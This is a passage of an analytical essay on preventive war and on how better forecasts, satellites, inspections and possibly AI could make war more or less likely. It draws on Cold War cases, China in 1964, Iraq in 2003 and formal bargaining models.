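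In *An Economic Theory of War* (2018), Monteiro and Debs agree with Powell that economic growth very rarely shifts power quickly. A forecast of slow economic decline therefore describes a common situation that seldom leads to war, while a forecast of a sudden military breakthrough describes an event with few precedents of any kind.

### The Soviet Union, 1946 to 1954

American officials discussed preventive war against the Soviet Union more openly than governments usually do. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country that wasn't a firm ally make atomic weapons. But the American atomic monopoly offered less of an opportunity than it seemed to. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947. In May 1949 a military committee reported that even an atomic attack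 on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of western Europe in the meantime.

After the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. A team led by Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote the review, known as NSC-68, between February and April 1950, according to the chapter *NSC-68* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. The review estimated that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954 and that 100 bombs on American targets would seriously damage the country. Officials came to call 1954 the year of maximum danger. The date depended on a threshold for the Soviet stockpile, much as the KGB's later warning depended on a threshold.

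Nitze's team considered attacking first and advised against it. They thought that atomic bombs alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that many Americans and even more western Europeans would find a surprise attack repugnant. They recommended rearmament, and Congress paid for it after the Korean War began in June 1950. Annual defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, or from 4.6 to 12.8 per cent of national income.

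Historian Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) found that American policy closely followed the expected military balance. Officials who thought the country weak in 1950 and 1951 advised caution, then became more aggressive once the new forces arrived. In 1951, the United States did not plan to use force to reopen the roads to West Berlin if the Soviet Union closed them. By 1952 it did, and it was prepared to fight a general war if the city was attacked. Fear of a closing window thus made leaders more willing to risk a war they would not start, an effect that does not show up in studies that count only wars.

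The pressure to attack was probably greatest in 1953 and 1954, when the United States had a large lead and expected to lose it. Eisenhower raised the question of whether to attack in his letter to Dulles. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed that the United States consider deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that this would violate the country's founding principles. Eisenhower told officers that year that victory would leave a ruined, starving territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok that nobody could govern. By the end of the year, official policy stated that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war".

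Van Evera counts this peace as a failed prediction of his theory. He attributes the peace to the expected cost of war, the disapproval of allies and the prospect that American superiority would give way to equality, not inferiority. The influence of the moral objection is harder to judge, because officials can sincerely raise it when they already have practical reasons to refuse. Before 1950 the main restraint was probably that an American attack would not have won the war. By 1954 it was the cost of winning, together with the option of building enough forces to deter a Soviet attack.

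The year of maximum danger, 1954, passed without a Soviet attack. Later estimates put the Soviet stockpile that year at about 150 bombs, not far below the forecast, but the United States had about 1,700. Eisenhower had already rejected planning around a predicted date of attack. In April 1953 he told reporters that anybody who based his defence on predicting the day and hour of an attack was "crazy", and that the country needed a level of preparation it could sustain for years.

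### China, 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy believed that a Chinese bomb would upset world politics intolerably. In July 1963, when Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, Kennedy told him to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American planners then examined both air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

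Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, questioned the forecast behind these plans. China would certainly get a bomb, but he thought a small arsenal would change little, because China could not use it without risking a far heavier American attack. In an April 1964 study, he added that the United States might not have found all the important sites, and that China could rebuild what it lost within a few years. He concluded that the benefits of attacking did not justify major political damage or military risks.

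President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers reached much the same conclusion on 15 September. They would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack at that time, though they would reconsider if the United States and China were already fighting for some other reason. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

In late August, American intelligence had wrongly predicted that the test would come after the end of the year. Analysts had also expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium from a plant that they believed was not yet producing any suitable for weapons. A strike planned on their information might have missed the most important target. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, found that preventive attacks generally fail to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which supports the planners' caution.

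Everyone in this case expected China to become stronger soon. The decisive restraint was officials' doubt that the change would matter very much or that a strike would prevent it. The lack of Soviet support and the risk of a wider war in Asia made a strike for such a modest and temporary gain even less attractive.

### The "window of vulnerability"

American alarm about missile silos in the late 1970s rested on a comparison of silo and warhead counts. The United States had about 1,050 land-based missiles in silos. The largest Soviet missiles, the SS-18s, could together carry about 3,000 warheads, enough to aim two at every silo and keep some in reserve.

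The forecast depended heavily on accuracy. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *r*, and half of all warheads land within a distance *c* of their target, the chance that one warhead destroys its silo is

1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²)

If that chance is 80 per cent, two independent warheads aimed at each silo would leave 4 per cent of the silos intact, or about 40 missiles. If *c* is a third larger than the analysts thought, the chance falls to about 60 per cent and about 170 missiles survive. An error of that size was realistic. In 1985 the press reported that the CIA had lowered its estimate of the accuracy of another Soviet missile, the SS-19, by about a third.

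Soviet planners also had to allow for the American response. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that they could not rule out a "launch under attack", in which the United States would fire its missiles before Soviet warheads hit the silos. The article added that visible Soviet superiority might be counterproductive, because it could provoke the United States into rearming.

In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission noted that submarines would survive such an attack, but it also recommended putting 100 new MX missiles into existing silos. It probably would not have done so if it had expected the Soviet Union to destroy those silos soon. During the same period, the KGB's computer model showed the Soviet Union falling behind. Analysts on each side warned that the other was gaining a dangerous advantage, so at least one set of warnings was badly misleading.

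The American government responded to the predicted vulnerability by buying missiles, bombers and submarines. Attacking the Soviet Union first would have provoked the retaliation that the American government feared. The damage a nuclear war would cause was the strongest restraint on both governments, and the option of building up arms made it easier for the United States to wait.

### Which restraints a better forecast would change

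AI forecasting would most directly affect the doubts that protected China from a strike in 1964. A system that found every nuclear site in satellite photographs would remove one of Robert Johnson's main objections to a strike. If it also showed how quickly China could rebuild, it would strengthen another. With a more accurate estimate that August, the president's advisers would have known they had weeks left rather than months. That might have hurried them, but they had already decided they could tolerate a Chinese bomb.

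Estimates of how difficult and destructive a war would be could also change. The 1949 committee helped weaken the case for attacking the Soviet Union by showing that the available bombs would not win the war. A modern staff could run such a study thousands of times. But no plausible improvement in forecasting would make it safe to attack a country whose missile submarines nobody can find.

A forecast can affect whether leaders think they have time to build up their state's strength, though it cannot create the factories, money or allies they need to do so. NSC-68 predicted that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs within four years, and in that time the United States more than tripled its defence budget. If Nitze's team had predicted the same number within six months, rearmament would have looked like a much weaker alternative to war. Eisenhower's kind of preparation is less vulnerable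 to this danger because it does not depend on predicting the date correctly.

The moral objection depends least on the forecast. Ridgway would have had the same reason to oppose a provoked war even if the projected Soviet stockpile had been twice as large. Allied governments can likewise accept every figure in the attacker's assessment and still refuse to support an attack.

Politicians also have a personal reason to wait. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought it uncharacteristic of politicians to gamble everything on a "highly speculative long-term gain". A leader who attacks bears the political consequences herself, but she can leave the problem to a successor if she waits. Levy doubts that politicians are as restrained as Brodie believed, because people often take large risks to avoid a loss. This restraint would weaken further if an AI forecast made the loss seem more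 certain than it was.

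## Whether better information makes war less likely: the theory

American planners held back from attacking China's nuclear sites in 1964 partly because they were unsure where the sites were and how soon China could rebuild them. Better information might have made an attack more likely. By contrast, the best-known theory about information and war holds that governments fight because they misjudge each other and would settle if they knew the true balance of power. The theory is strongest when governments disagree about who would win today, and much weaker when they agree that one of them is in decline.

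### When both sides expect to do well

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Fearon, who quotes him, illustrates the point with two states dividing $100, where a war would cost each $20. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both.

When two sides agree about the balance, their estimated chances of winning add up to 100 per cent. In Fearon's example the estimates can add up to 140 before no bargain is acceptable to both, because the war would cost the two sides $40 in total. The less they would lose by fighting, the less they can disagree and still find a bargain. Suppose that in the invented case each country would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the province by going to war. The president's staff gives her a 65 per cent chance of winning, and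 the neighbour's staff gives its own side 60 per cent. These add up to 125, five points above the limit of 120, so no division is acceptable to both. If both staffs accepted 65 and 35, any division that gave her country between 55 and 75 per cent of the province's value would be at least as good for both as a war.

In February 1904, Russian and Japanese estimates of their own chances of winning added up to almost 150 percent. Japan had much better intelligence about the Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army. Russian leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack, so they made no real concessions in the proposals the two governments exchanged in 1903. Most historians who have examined the case closely think Japan would have compromised. If both governments had believed the same forecast,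 it could plausibly have prevented this war.

Political scientists disagree about whether optimism on both sides can lead fully rational governments into war. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, compare the problem to a bet on dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to bet, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice may like her chances with a four, but Bob won't bet with a three or less, so if he agrees to bet, she can at best tie. Both can work this out, so neither bets on a four. The same reasoning then rules out a five. Two sixes would tie and cost both players the fee, so nobody bets. Likewise, if a rival is willing to fight, a government should treat that as evidence that it has overrated its own chances.

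Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that Fey and Ramsay's model lets either side impose peace, which no real state can do if its rival prefers war. In their own model, one state makes a final offer without knowing how strong its rival is. Suppose a strong rival would win a war 60 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the stake by fighting. A strong rival will accept no less than half the stake, and a weak one no less than a fifth. If the two types are equally likely, offering a fifth gives the first state 55 per cent of the stake on average, after war losses, while offering half gives it 50 per cent. It therefore offers a fifth, and war follows if the rival is strong. If it knew the rival's strength, it would offer just enough for the rival to accept, and there would be no war.

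This reply leaves Blainey's argument as one possible explanation of war, but not the only one. In a later paper, Fey and Ramsay found that when either side can start a war alone, a war can begin even if both are pessimistic about winning. Fearon adds that two governments can agree about the military balance and still fight, because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary, Jagow, wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and when Russia warned Germany three days later, the warning had little effect. A system that counted Russian divisions perfectly would not have shown Jagow whether Russia was bluffing.

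### Why rivals would go on disagreeing

Fearon gives three possible reasons for conflicting estimates: emotion, the difficulty of the problem and private information. AI could help most with the second. Two staffs with the same facts about aircraft and terrain can reach different conclusions because they reason differently. A good shared model might bring their estimates closer, but it could not supply facts that one side is hiding.

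A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or conceal it to keep the advantage of surprise. Japan could not settle its dispute with Russia by describing its army, because the Russians had no reason to believe the description, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) argues that states could often prove their military capabilities, because soldiers and leaders have found many easy and credible ways to demonstrate them. States keep military secrets even when they could reveal them without effort or expense.

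States may also create new secrets. *Secrecy and War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2006, journal article 2008) models two states that begin with no private information and invest in their armed forces before they bargain. Each chooses to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. If both sides could predict each other's forces exactly and always reached a deal, either could secretly spend less and still get the same deal, so its rival could no longer rely on the prediction. If AI made airfields and shipyards easier to watch, governments would have more reason to invest in strengths that are harder to see, such as software, training and war plans.

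Two governments with equally good AI could still get different answers, because each would run its own system on its own secret data. They might agree to enter their secrets into a joint system that revealed only the final estimate, but each would have a reason to enter false figures. A neutral institute could publish an estimate based only on public data. Leaders who trust their AI might also become worse at the reasoning in the dice example. A president whose software gives her a 65 per cent chance of winning may decide that her neighbour's software is inferior, when she ought to ask what her neighbour knows.

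AI would probably help a great power assess a small state more than it would help two great powers assess each other, because a small state has fewer ways to conceal information. Better assessments could lead to more settlements, but they would also make the small state easier to attack.

Even perfect disclosure might not let an outsider predict particular wars. According to *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), any condition thought to explain war must also exist among states that do not fight, because otherwise governments would notice it and adjust. If so, whether a crisis ends in war depends largely on things that nobody could observe beforehand.

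### When agreement is the problem

Blainey's argument fails for preventive war. Fearon stresses that in his model the declining state attacks even though the two sides agree about relative power, and partly because they agree. If its leaders did not know their state would decline, they would accept the deal on offer. A forecast that convinces both governments can therefore reveal a commitment problem that neither had noticed, without giving them a way to solve it.

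Uncertainty can also hold governments back. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) summarises research by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, who included third parties in their measure of uncertainty and found that states tend to avoid war when they cannot tell how it would end. A potential attacker that doesn't know whether its target's allies will fight has a reason to wait. A confident AI forecast that the allies would stay out would remove that reason. Doubt about a rival's secret weapons is more likely to lead a government to attack, so the effect of better information depends on which doubt it removes.

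### A more accurate forecast

In the earlier example of an uncertain decline, the state attacks if it puts the probability of a power shift above about 0.64. If its leaders believe the probability is 0.5, they stay at peace. Suppose they then acquire a well-calibrated AI system that gives a probability of 0.9 in half of all cases and 0.1 in the other half. They attack whenever it gives 0.9, so the more accurate forecast raises the chance of war from zero to 50 per cent. In one in ten of these wars, the state attacks to prevent a power shift that would not have happened.

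If the leaders initially put the probability of a shift at 0.7, they attack when they have no forecast. In 30 per cent of cases no shift is coming, and leaders with perfect knowledge would then stay at peace.

| Leaders' starting belief | Chance of war with no forecast | With a forecast of 0.9 or 0.1 | With perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 75% | 70% |

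The third column assumes that the system is well calibrated, so its estimates must average out to the starting belief. If that belief is 0.7, the system gives an estimate of 0.9 three-quarters of the time. Better information can only make leaders who start below the threshold more likely to attack, and leaders who start above it less likely.

A mediocre forecast can be more dangerous than either ignorance or perfect knowledge. Suppose leaders think the probability of a shift in power is 0.5, and would attack if it rose to about 0.65. They use a system that catches every real shift but also raises an alarm in 54 per cent of the cases without one. An alarm raises their estimate to about 0.65, just enough for an attack, and the system raises one 77 per cent of the time. With no system they would not attack, and with a perfect one they would attack only 50 per cent of the time, so an adviser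 who wanted a war would prefer the mediocre system.

Governments will still want the better forecast, because it can raise their own expected payoff while their rival bears much of the harm. The state that started at 0.5 could expect, by its own estimate, 5.5 from the best possible peace. With the system that forecasts either 0.9 or 0.1, it gets 5 from a war half the time and 6.94 from a more secure peace the other half, for an average of 5.97.

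The example leaves out two things that could favour peace. Leaders have a reason to wait if they expect a much better forecast next year and could still win then, as in the earlier calculation about advance warning. The rival in the example also does nothing in response, whereas a real one might change its plans if it knew it was being watched.

### An arms programme that nobody has seen

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that a state's decision to begin an arms programme depends on how its rival would respond. If the rival would certainly see the programme and attack before the weapons were ready, the state has no reason to begin, and peace holds. If the rival might miss it, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present the finished weapons as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so finding no evidence of a programme no longer reassures it. It may then attack without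 conclusive evidence, sometimes to stop a programme that does not exist.

An example with invented figures shows how much detection matters. Suppose the arming state gains 10 from finished weapons, spends 2 on the programme and loses 20 if it is attacked. Its rival attacks if it finds a programme, or if it finds nothing but thinks a hidden programme is at least 64 per cent likely. Being predictable would hurt either side. If the first state always armed, its rival would always attack and arming would be pointless, but if it never armed, its rival would never attack and it would gain by arming.

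Let *s* be the chance of detecting a programme. The arming state is indifferent between its two choices when the chance that its rival holds back after finding nothing equals

2/(10 − 30*s*)

Its own chance of arming, *q*, has to leave the rival indifferent too, which requires

*q*(1 − *s*)/(1 − *qs*) = 0.64

| Chance of detecting a programme | Chance that the state arms | Chance of attack if its rival finds nothing | Overall chance of war |
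|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 66% | 71% | 73% |
| 20% | 69% | 50% | 57% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Above a detection rate of about 27 per cent, a state is better off not arming, so it stops and its rival has nothing to fear. Imperfect detection can therefore keep the peace, although the exact rate depends on the invented payoffs. Below that rate, 36 per cent of the attacks made without evidence hit a state that has no programme. If the attacker had less to lose from preventive war, it would attack at a lower probability of a programme, and a larger share of these attacks would be mistakes. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how such a mistake can happen. The American government feared that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended it in 1991.

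An AI system that finds hidden factories can give a rival a reason not to arm, but one that estimates how likely the rival is to arm may not. Suppose a language model puts the chance of a secret programme at 70 per cent because the rival has the motive and the engineers. That estimate would be the same whether or not the rival built anything, so holding back would not make the rival any safer from attack. If a system can find the factory itself, the danger of attack depends on whether the rival builds one.

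The model's detection system never raises a false alarm, whereas a real one looking for a rare programme could raise many. The peace the model produces also depends on a standing threat of preventive war. And detection cannot deter economic growth, which no government hides.

### Who holds the forecast

A secret forecast can cause a war that an open one would prevent. Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but its maintenance software finds metal fatigue that will ground part of its air force next year and cut that chance to 55 per cent. Its rival won't know about the fault until the aircraft are grounded. With the figures from the bargaining model, and with the rival making the demands as in Fearon's version, the rival offers half the stake this year, which would be just enough if nothing were changing. The declining state values that peace at 4.55 and a war at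 5, so it attacks. Had the rival known, it could have prevented the war by conceding 95 per cent of the stake for one year, and would have done much better than by fighting. But the declining state can't simply announce the fault, because any state would like its rival to believe that it will accept no less than 95 per cent.

*Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can pay to learn its own strength in secret before it receives a final offer. If learning is very expensive, the state does not learn, neither side has an information advantage, and there is no war. If learning is cheap, the state always learns and sometimes fights because it finds it is stronger than the offer implies. War is most likely at a moderate cost, when the side making the offer cannot tell whether its rival has learned its strength. With the values used in one of the paper's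 illustrations, the chance of war is about 17 per cent when learning is cheap, rises towards 33 per cent as the cost increases, and then drops to zero.

Cheaper AI analysis could therefore make war more likely at first and less likely later. In the paper, secret learning can also prevent a war when a state discovers that it is weaker than it thought and accepts an offer it would otherwise have refused. The model covers strength in a single crisis, so it applies less to forecasts of a slow decline.

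If both sides keep their forecasts secret, each has to guess what the other's shows. Even if both forecasts are very accurate and show the same power shift, the rising state could fear an attack and hurry its weapons into service, which would alarm the declining state further. Both governments would know the balance of power, but neither would know from this whether the other was about to act on it.

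An open forecast that both sides accept removes the guessing and gives the rising state a chance to respond. Suppose the president's staff in the invented case publishes its estimate that her country will lose its advantage in three years because of the neighbour's growth, aircraft and missiles. The neighbour could postpone the aircraft order within months and let inspectors count the missiles, but it could not limit its economic growth in the same way. If the weapons account for most of the expected shift, an offer to limit them can reach her well before the three years are over. If growth accounts for most of it, or the forecast appears only weeks before she has to decide, the neighbour has little it can usefully offer.

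A promise of good intentions would not be enough, because a hostile neighbour would make the same promise. *Hedging for Better Bets* offers a partial answer for a declining state that doesn't know whether its rival's aims conflict with its own. If the declining state adopts limited containment short of war, a hostile rival gains less by pretending to cooperate. Cooperation is then a more credible sign of good intentions, and in the paper's model it can dissuade the declining state from war even when the expected shift is large. Like other evidence of peaceful aims, this would not help in Fearon's model.

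AI could also make agreements easier to monitor. The two countries might sign a one-year limit on missiles, use software to check compliance against sensor data and inspection records, and renegotiate as the forecasts changed. This monitoring would expose cheating while the president could still respond, but it would not stop a much stronger neighbour from refusing to renew the agreement in the fifth year.

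### Leaders with reasons of their own

A dictator facing unrest may start a war to rally his supporters, and he may strengthen his position at home even if his army loses. If he does not need to win, an accurate forecast of defeat would not stop him. Other groups can also profit from a war that harms the country as a whole.

Published forecasts might restrain such a leader by showing people what they would lose in a war, but only if people believed the forecasts. A government that wanted to fight could publish a more favourable forecast from its own system, and voters would have no easy way to tell which was more accurate.

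## What satellites, inspections and sensors have done to deterrence

In the models of information and war, a better estimate can prevent an attack or cause one. Since 1945, satellites, inspections and sensors have several times greatly increased what governments knew about their rivals. The effects depended largely on whether a government learned how many weapons its rival had, how many it would have later, or where the rival kept them.

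### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced it had tested an intercontinental missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said such missiles were in mass production. American analysts could track the test flights, but they could not identify any operational missiles outside the test range. Many officials still expected a large Soviet lead, which became known as the missile gap.

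*Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), compares the February 1960 forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air force forecast | Joint forecast of the intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

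American analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy its first missile widely, because the Soviets kept testing it. But the missile was cumbersome and could not hold its fuel for long, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for smaller models. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find a trace of these workers. The air force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, but it also had a stake in the estimates. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that the armed services knew these estimates would affect their shares of the defence budget.

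The forecasts implied a window of vulnerability for the bombers that were then the core of the American deterrent. According to the air force's figures of August 1960, the Soviet Union would be able to cripple most American bomber bases in its first salvo by mid-1961. The CIA's figures implied that it would be able to do so by late 1961.

In August 1960, one flight of Corona, the first American photographic satellite, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By summer, better photographs had revealed two missile complexes and shown that many other suspected sites were empty. Early in September the agencies' estimates still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a CIA memorandum published by the State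 Department. On 21 September they settled on 10 to 25, in an estimate printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), and the window of vulnerability had disappeared without either side scrapping a missile.

The new estimate was also right about the near future. It predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and there were 91. The analysts could predict this because they had seen some sites under construction and knew roughly how long a site took to build. They declined to give a number beyond mid-1963, partly because they thought Soviet leaders might not have decided on one. The air force dissented again and predicted about 250.

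President Kennedy had responded to the supposed gap by tripling the rate of US missile submarine construction and doubling the country's capacity to produce land-based missiles. He kept both decisions after the gap had vanished. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972) quotes his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, calling the programme a "hedge" against what Soviet factories might produce later. The United States no longer feared an early attack once it knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, but it still did not know how many to expect in 1966.

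The photographs also showed where the missiles were. The launch sites had little protection, and a crew on routine standby could need up to three hours to fire. On 5 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House official Carl Kaysen proposed planning a limited nuclear first strike on the few Soviet missiles. Such a plan would have made little sense against 200 missiles in unknown places. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001) explains that Kaysen wanted an alternative to the existing war plan, which involved thousands of nuclear weapons. Two weeks later General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers, advised Kennedy that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had found the key Soviet weapons. Kaysen's plan was for a crisis that had already turned violent, not for preventive war, and Kennedy was more interested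 in avoiding the use of nuclear weapons.

The photographs that showed the United States its window of vulnerability was false also exposed a real one for the Soviet Union, and Soviet leaders understood this. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, hinted in a speech that the United States knew how weak the Soviet missile force was. The Soviet defence minister accused the Americans of preparing a surprise attack. Kahan and Long think the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 mainly to repair the nuclear balance quickly and cheaply. Khrushchev may also have wanted to defend Cuba or put pressure on Berlin, among other possible motives, so the photographs were at most one cause of that crisis.

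### Do satellites prevent serious disputes?

Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, looked for a more general effect in pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Militarised disputes that killed many people were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they argue that satellites make surprise attacks harder. Unlike a human spy, a satellite largely keeps working when its target knows about it, so a government planning an attack has to assume that its rival will see the troops gathering.

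The correlation is easier to establish than the cause, because states with satellites differ from other states in ways that also affect war. The first three to operate them, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, already had nuclear weapons. The superpowers also acquired satellites in the same years as their first missiles that could survive an attack, so starting a war was becoming more dangerous just as surprise was becoming harder. Researchers can adjust for wealth and nuclear weapons, but not for everything that leads a government to buy a satellite. Some of the bias could also make satellites look less effective at preventing war than they are, since a government that expects trouble has more reason to buy one.

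The explanation based on surprise also does not easily account for why a potential attacker's having its own satellites is associated with fewer serious disputes, since good photographs should help it choose targets. Perhaps the photographs also show it that a war would be harder than it had thought, or perhaps weaker rivals give way to states that can afford satellites.

A much stronger attacker may not need surprise. In the winter of 2021–22, satellites photographed Russian troops massing around Ukraine and the American government publicised what it knew, but Russia still invaded in February 2022. Gartzke and Early had written before the invasion that exposure is not always enough to stop aggression.

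### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. They thought it could build a bomb within a year if it obtained the nuclear material abroad, and otherwise probably not until 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find the nuclear evidence compelling. An important part of that evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy some aluminium tubes, but specialists at the Energy Department doubted that the tubes were meant for enriching uranium.

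United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after an absence of almost four years. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, told the Security Council that they had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Hans Blix's teams, which were responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had found no stockpiles, but Iraq had not accounted for everything it once possessed. Blix said the remaining work would take months, but the American-led invasion began on 20 March.

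The inspectors were right about the nuclear programme, and investigators later found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons either. The inspectors' reports did not prevent the war, partly because a search that finds nothing reassures only people who think it would have found a hidden programme if one existed. Suppose leaders are 90 per cent sure that a hidden programme exists before the search begins.

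| Chance that inspectors would find a real programme | Leaders' belief in a programme after inspectors find nothing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 8% |

American officials had reason to place themselves near the top of this table. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large Iraqi nuclear programme that earlier inspections had largely missed. On 16 March 2003 Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong. Saddam Hussein made the inspectors' task harder, because he had obstructed earlier inspections and, according to post-war investigators, wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons.

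Even a perfect search could only have shown what weapons Iraq had in 2003. The American government also feared what Iraq would do once sanctions weakened and the inspectors left. This fear had some basis, since the post-war investigators concluded that Saddam intended to resume weapons work when sanctions ended. No single report could have addressed it, but continued inspections could have for as long as Iraq admitted the inspectors.

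New evidence may also have mattered less than the decision to invade, which was already taking shape. The United States had well over 100,000 troops near Iraq by March 2003, and some officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found. That July the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told the Senate that the government had acted because it saw the existing evidence differently after the attacks of 11 September 2001, not because it had dramatic new evidence.

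AI could make a future search more or less convincing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) subtract the world's ability to detect a nuclear programme, *D*, from a state's ability to hide one, *P*. They set *P* at 20 and *D* at 50 today, in arbitrary units, so detection leads by 30. The model is meant to compare possible futures, not to predict one. They expect concealment tools to improve steadily, because companies develop general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. Detection has usually improved in bursts after a failure, as it did when inspectors gained new powers following the discoveries in Iraq.

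Their most useful point is that if both abilities change quickly, leaders will not know which row of the table applies to them. Leaders who thought detection rates of 50 and 90 per cent equally likely would still be 73 per cent sure that a programme existed after inspectors found nothing.

### The trade-off between openness and security

More thorough inspections would be more convincing, but they could also help an attacker. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that this is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that neither side is cheating, but not so much that it endangers the side being watched. Often no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

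Suppose the neighbour in the invented case offers to limit its missiles, which it keeps at 100 bases. The president's inspectors would have to visit at least 60 to be reasonably sure of catching any cheating. But if they saw more than 40, her air force would know enough to destroy most of the missiles in a surprise attack. The neighbour therefore can't safely accept the inspections she needs, even if it intends to keep its promise. Better protection can make such inspections acceptable. If the neighbour first built stronger shelters, so that an attacker needed to know about more than 70 bases, the two governments could agree to inspect any number from 60 to 70.

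Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, complained during the 1990s that the inspectors were spies. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and their targets included Saddam's security services. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspection system to eavesdrop on those services. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming by states in the past two centuries.

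The trade-off also fits the missile gap. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, and the Soviet government refused. Openness would have calmed many Americans, but it would also have shown them how weak Soviet long-range forces were and where to bomb those forces. It is hard to tell how often governments refuse monitoring for this reason, because a government that plans to cheat will also complain about spying.

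### Can AI find the weapons that are meant to survive?

Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better accuracy and sensors are making it harder to keep a second-strike capability. Their Belfer Center summary of the article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance that one American submarine-launched warhead would destroy a hardened silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent in 2017. If two warheads were aimed at each of 200 silos, and each had an independent chance of success, about 166 silos would have survived in 1985 and about two in 2017.

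Silos are in known locations, so accurate weapons are enough to endanger them. To hit mobile launchers and submarines, an attacker also needs to know where they currently are. The American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991, but radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved since. At times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Lieber and Press conclude that further cuts in nuclear arsenals could be dangerous, because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for extending their claim to American missile submarines.

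Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks that the main obstacle to a disarming strike is expense, which AI could reduce sharply by the mid-2030s by automating engineering work. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites that look for submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any surviving missiles. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the other side can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them, but the defender would have the advantage if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000.

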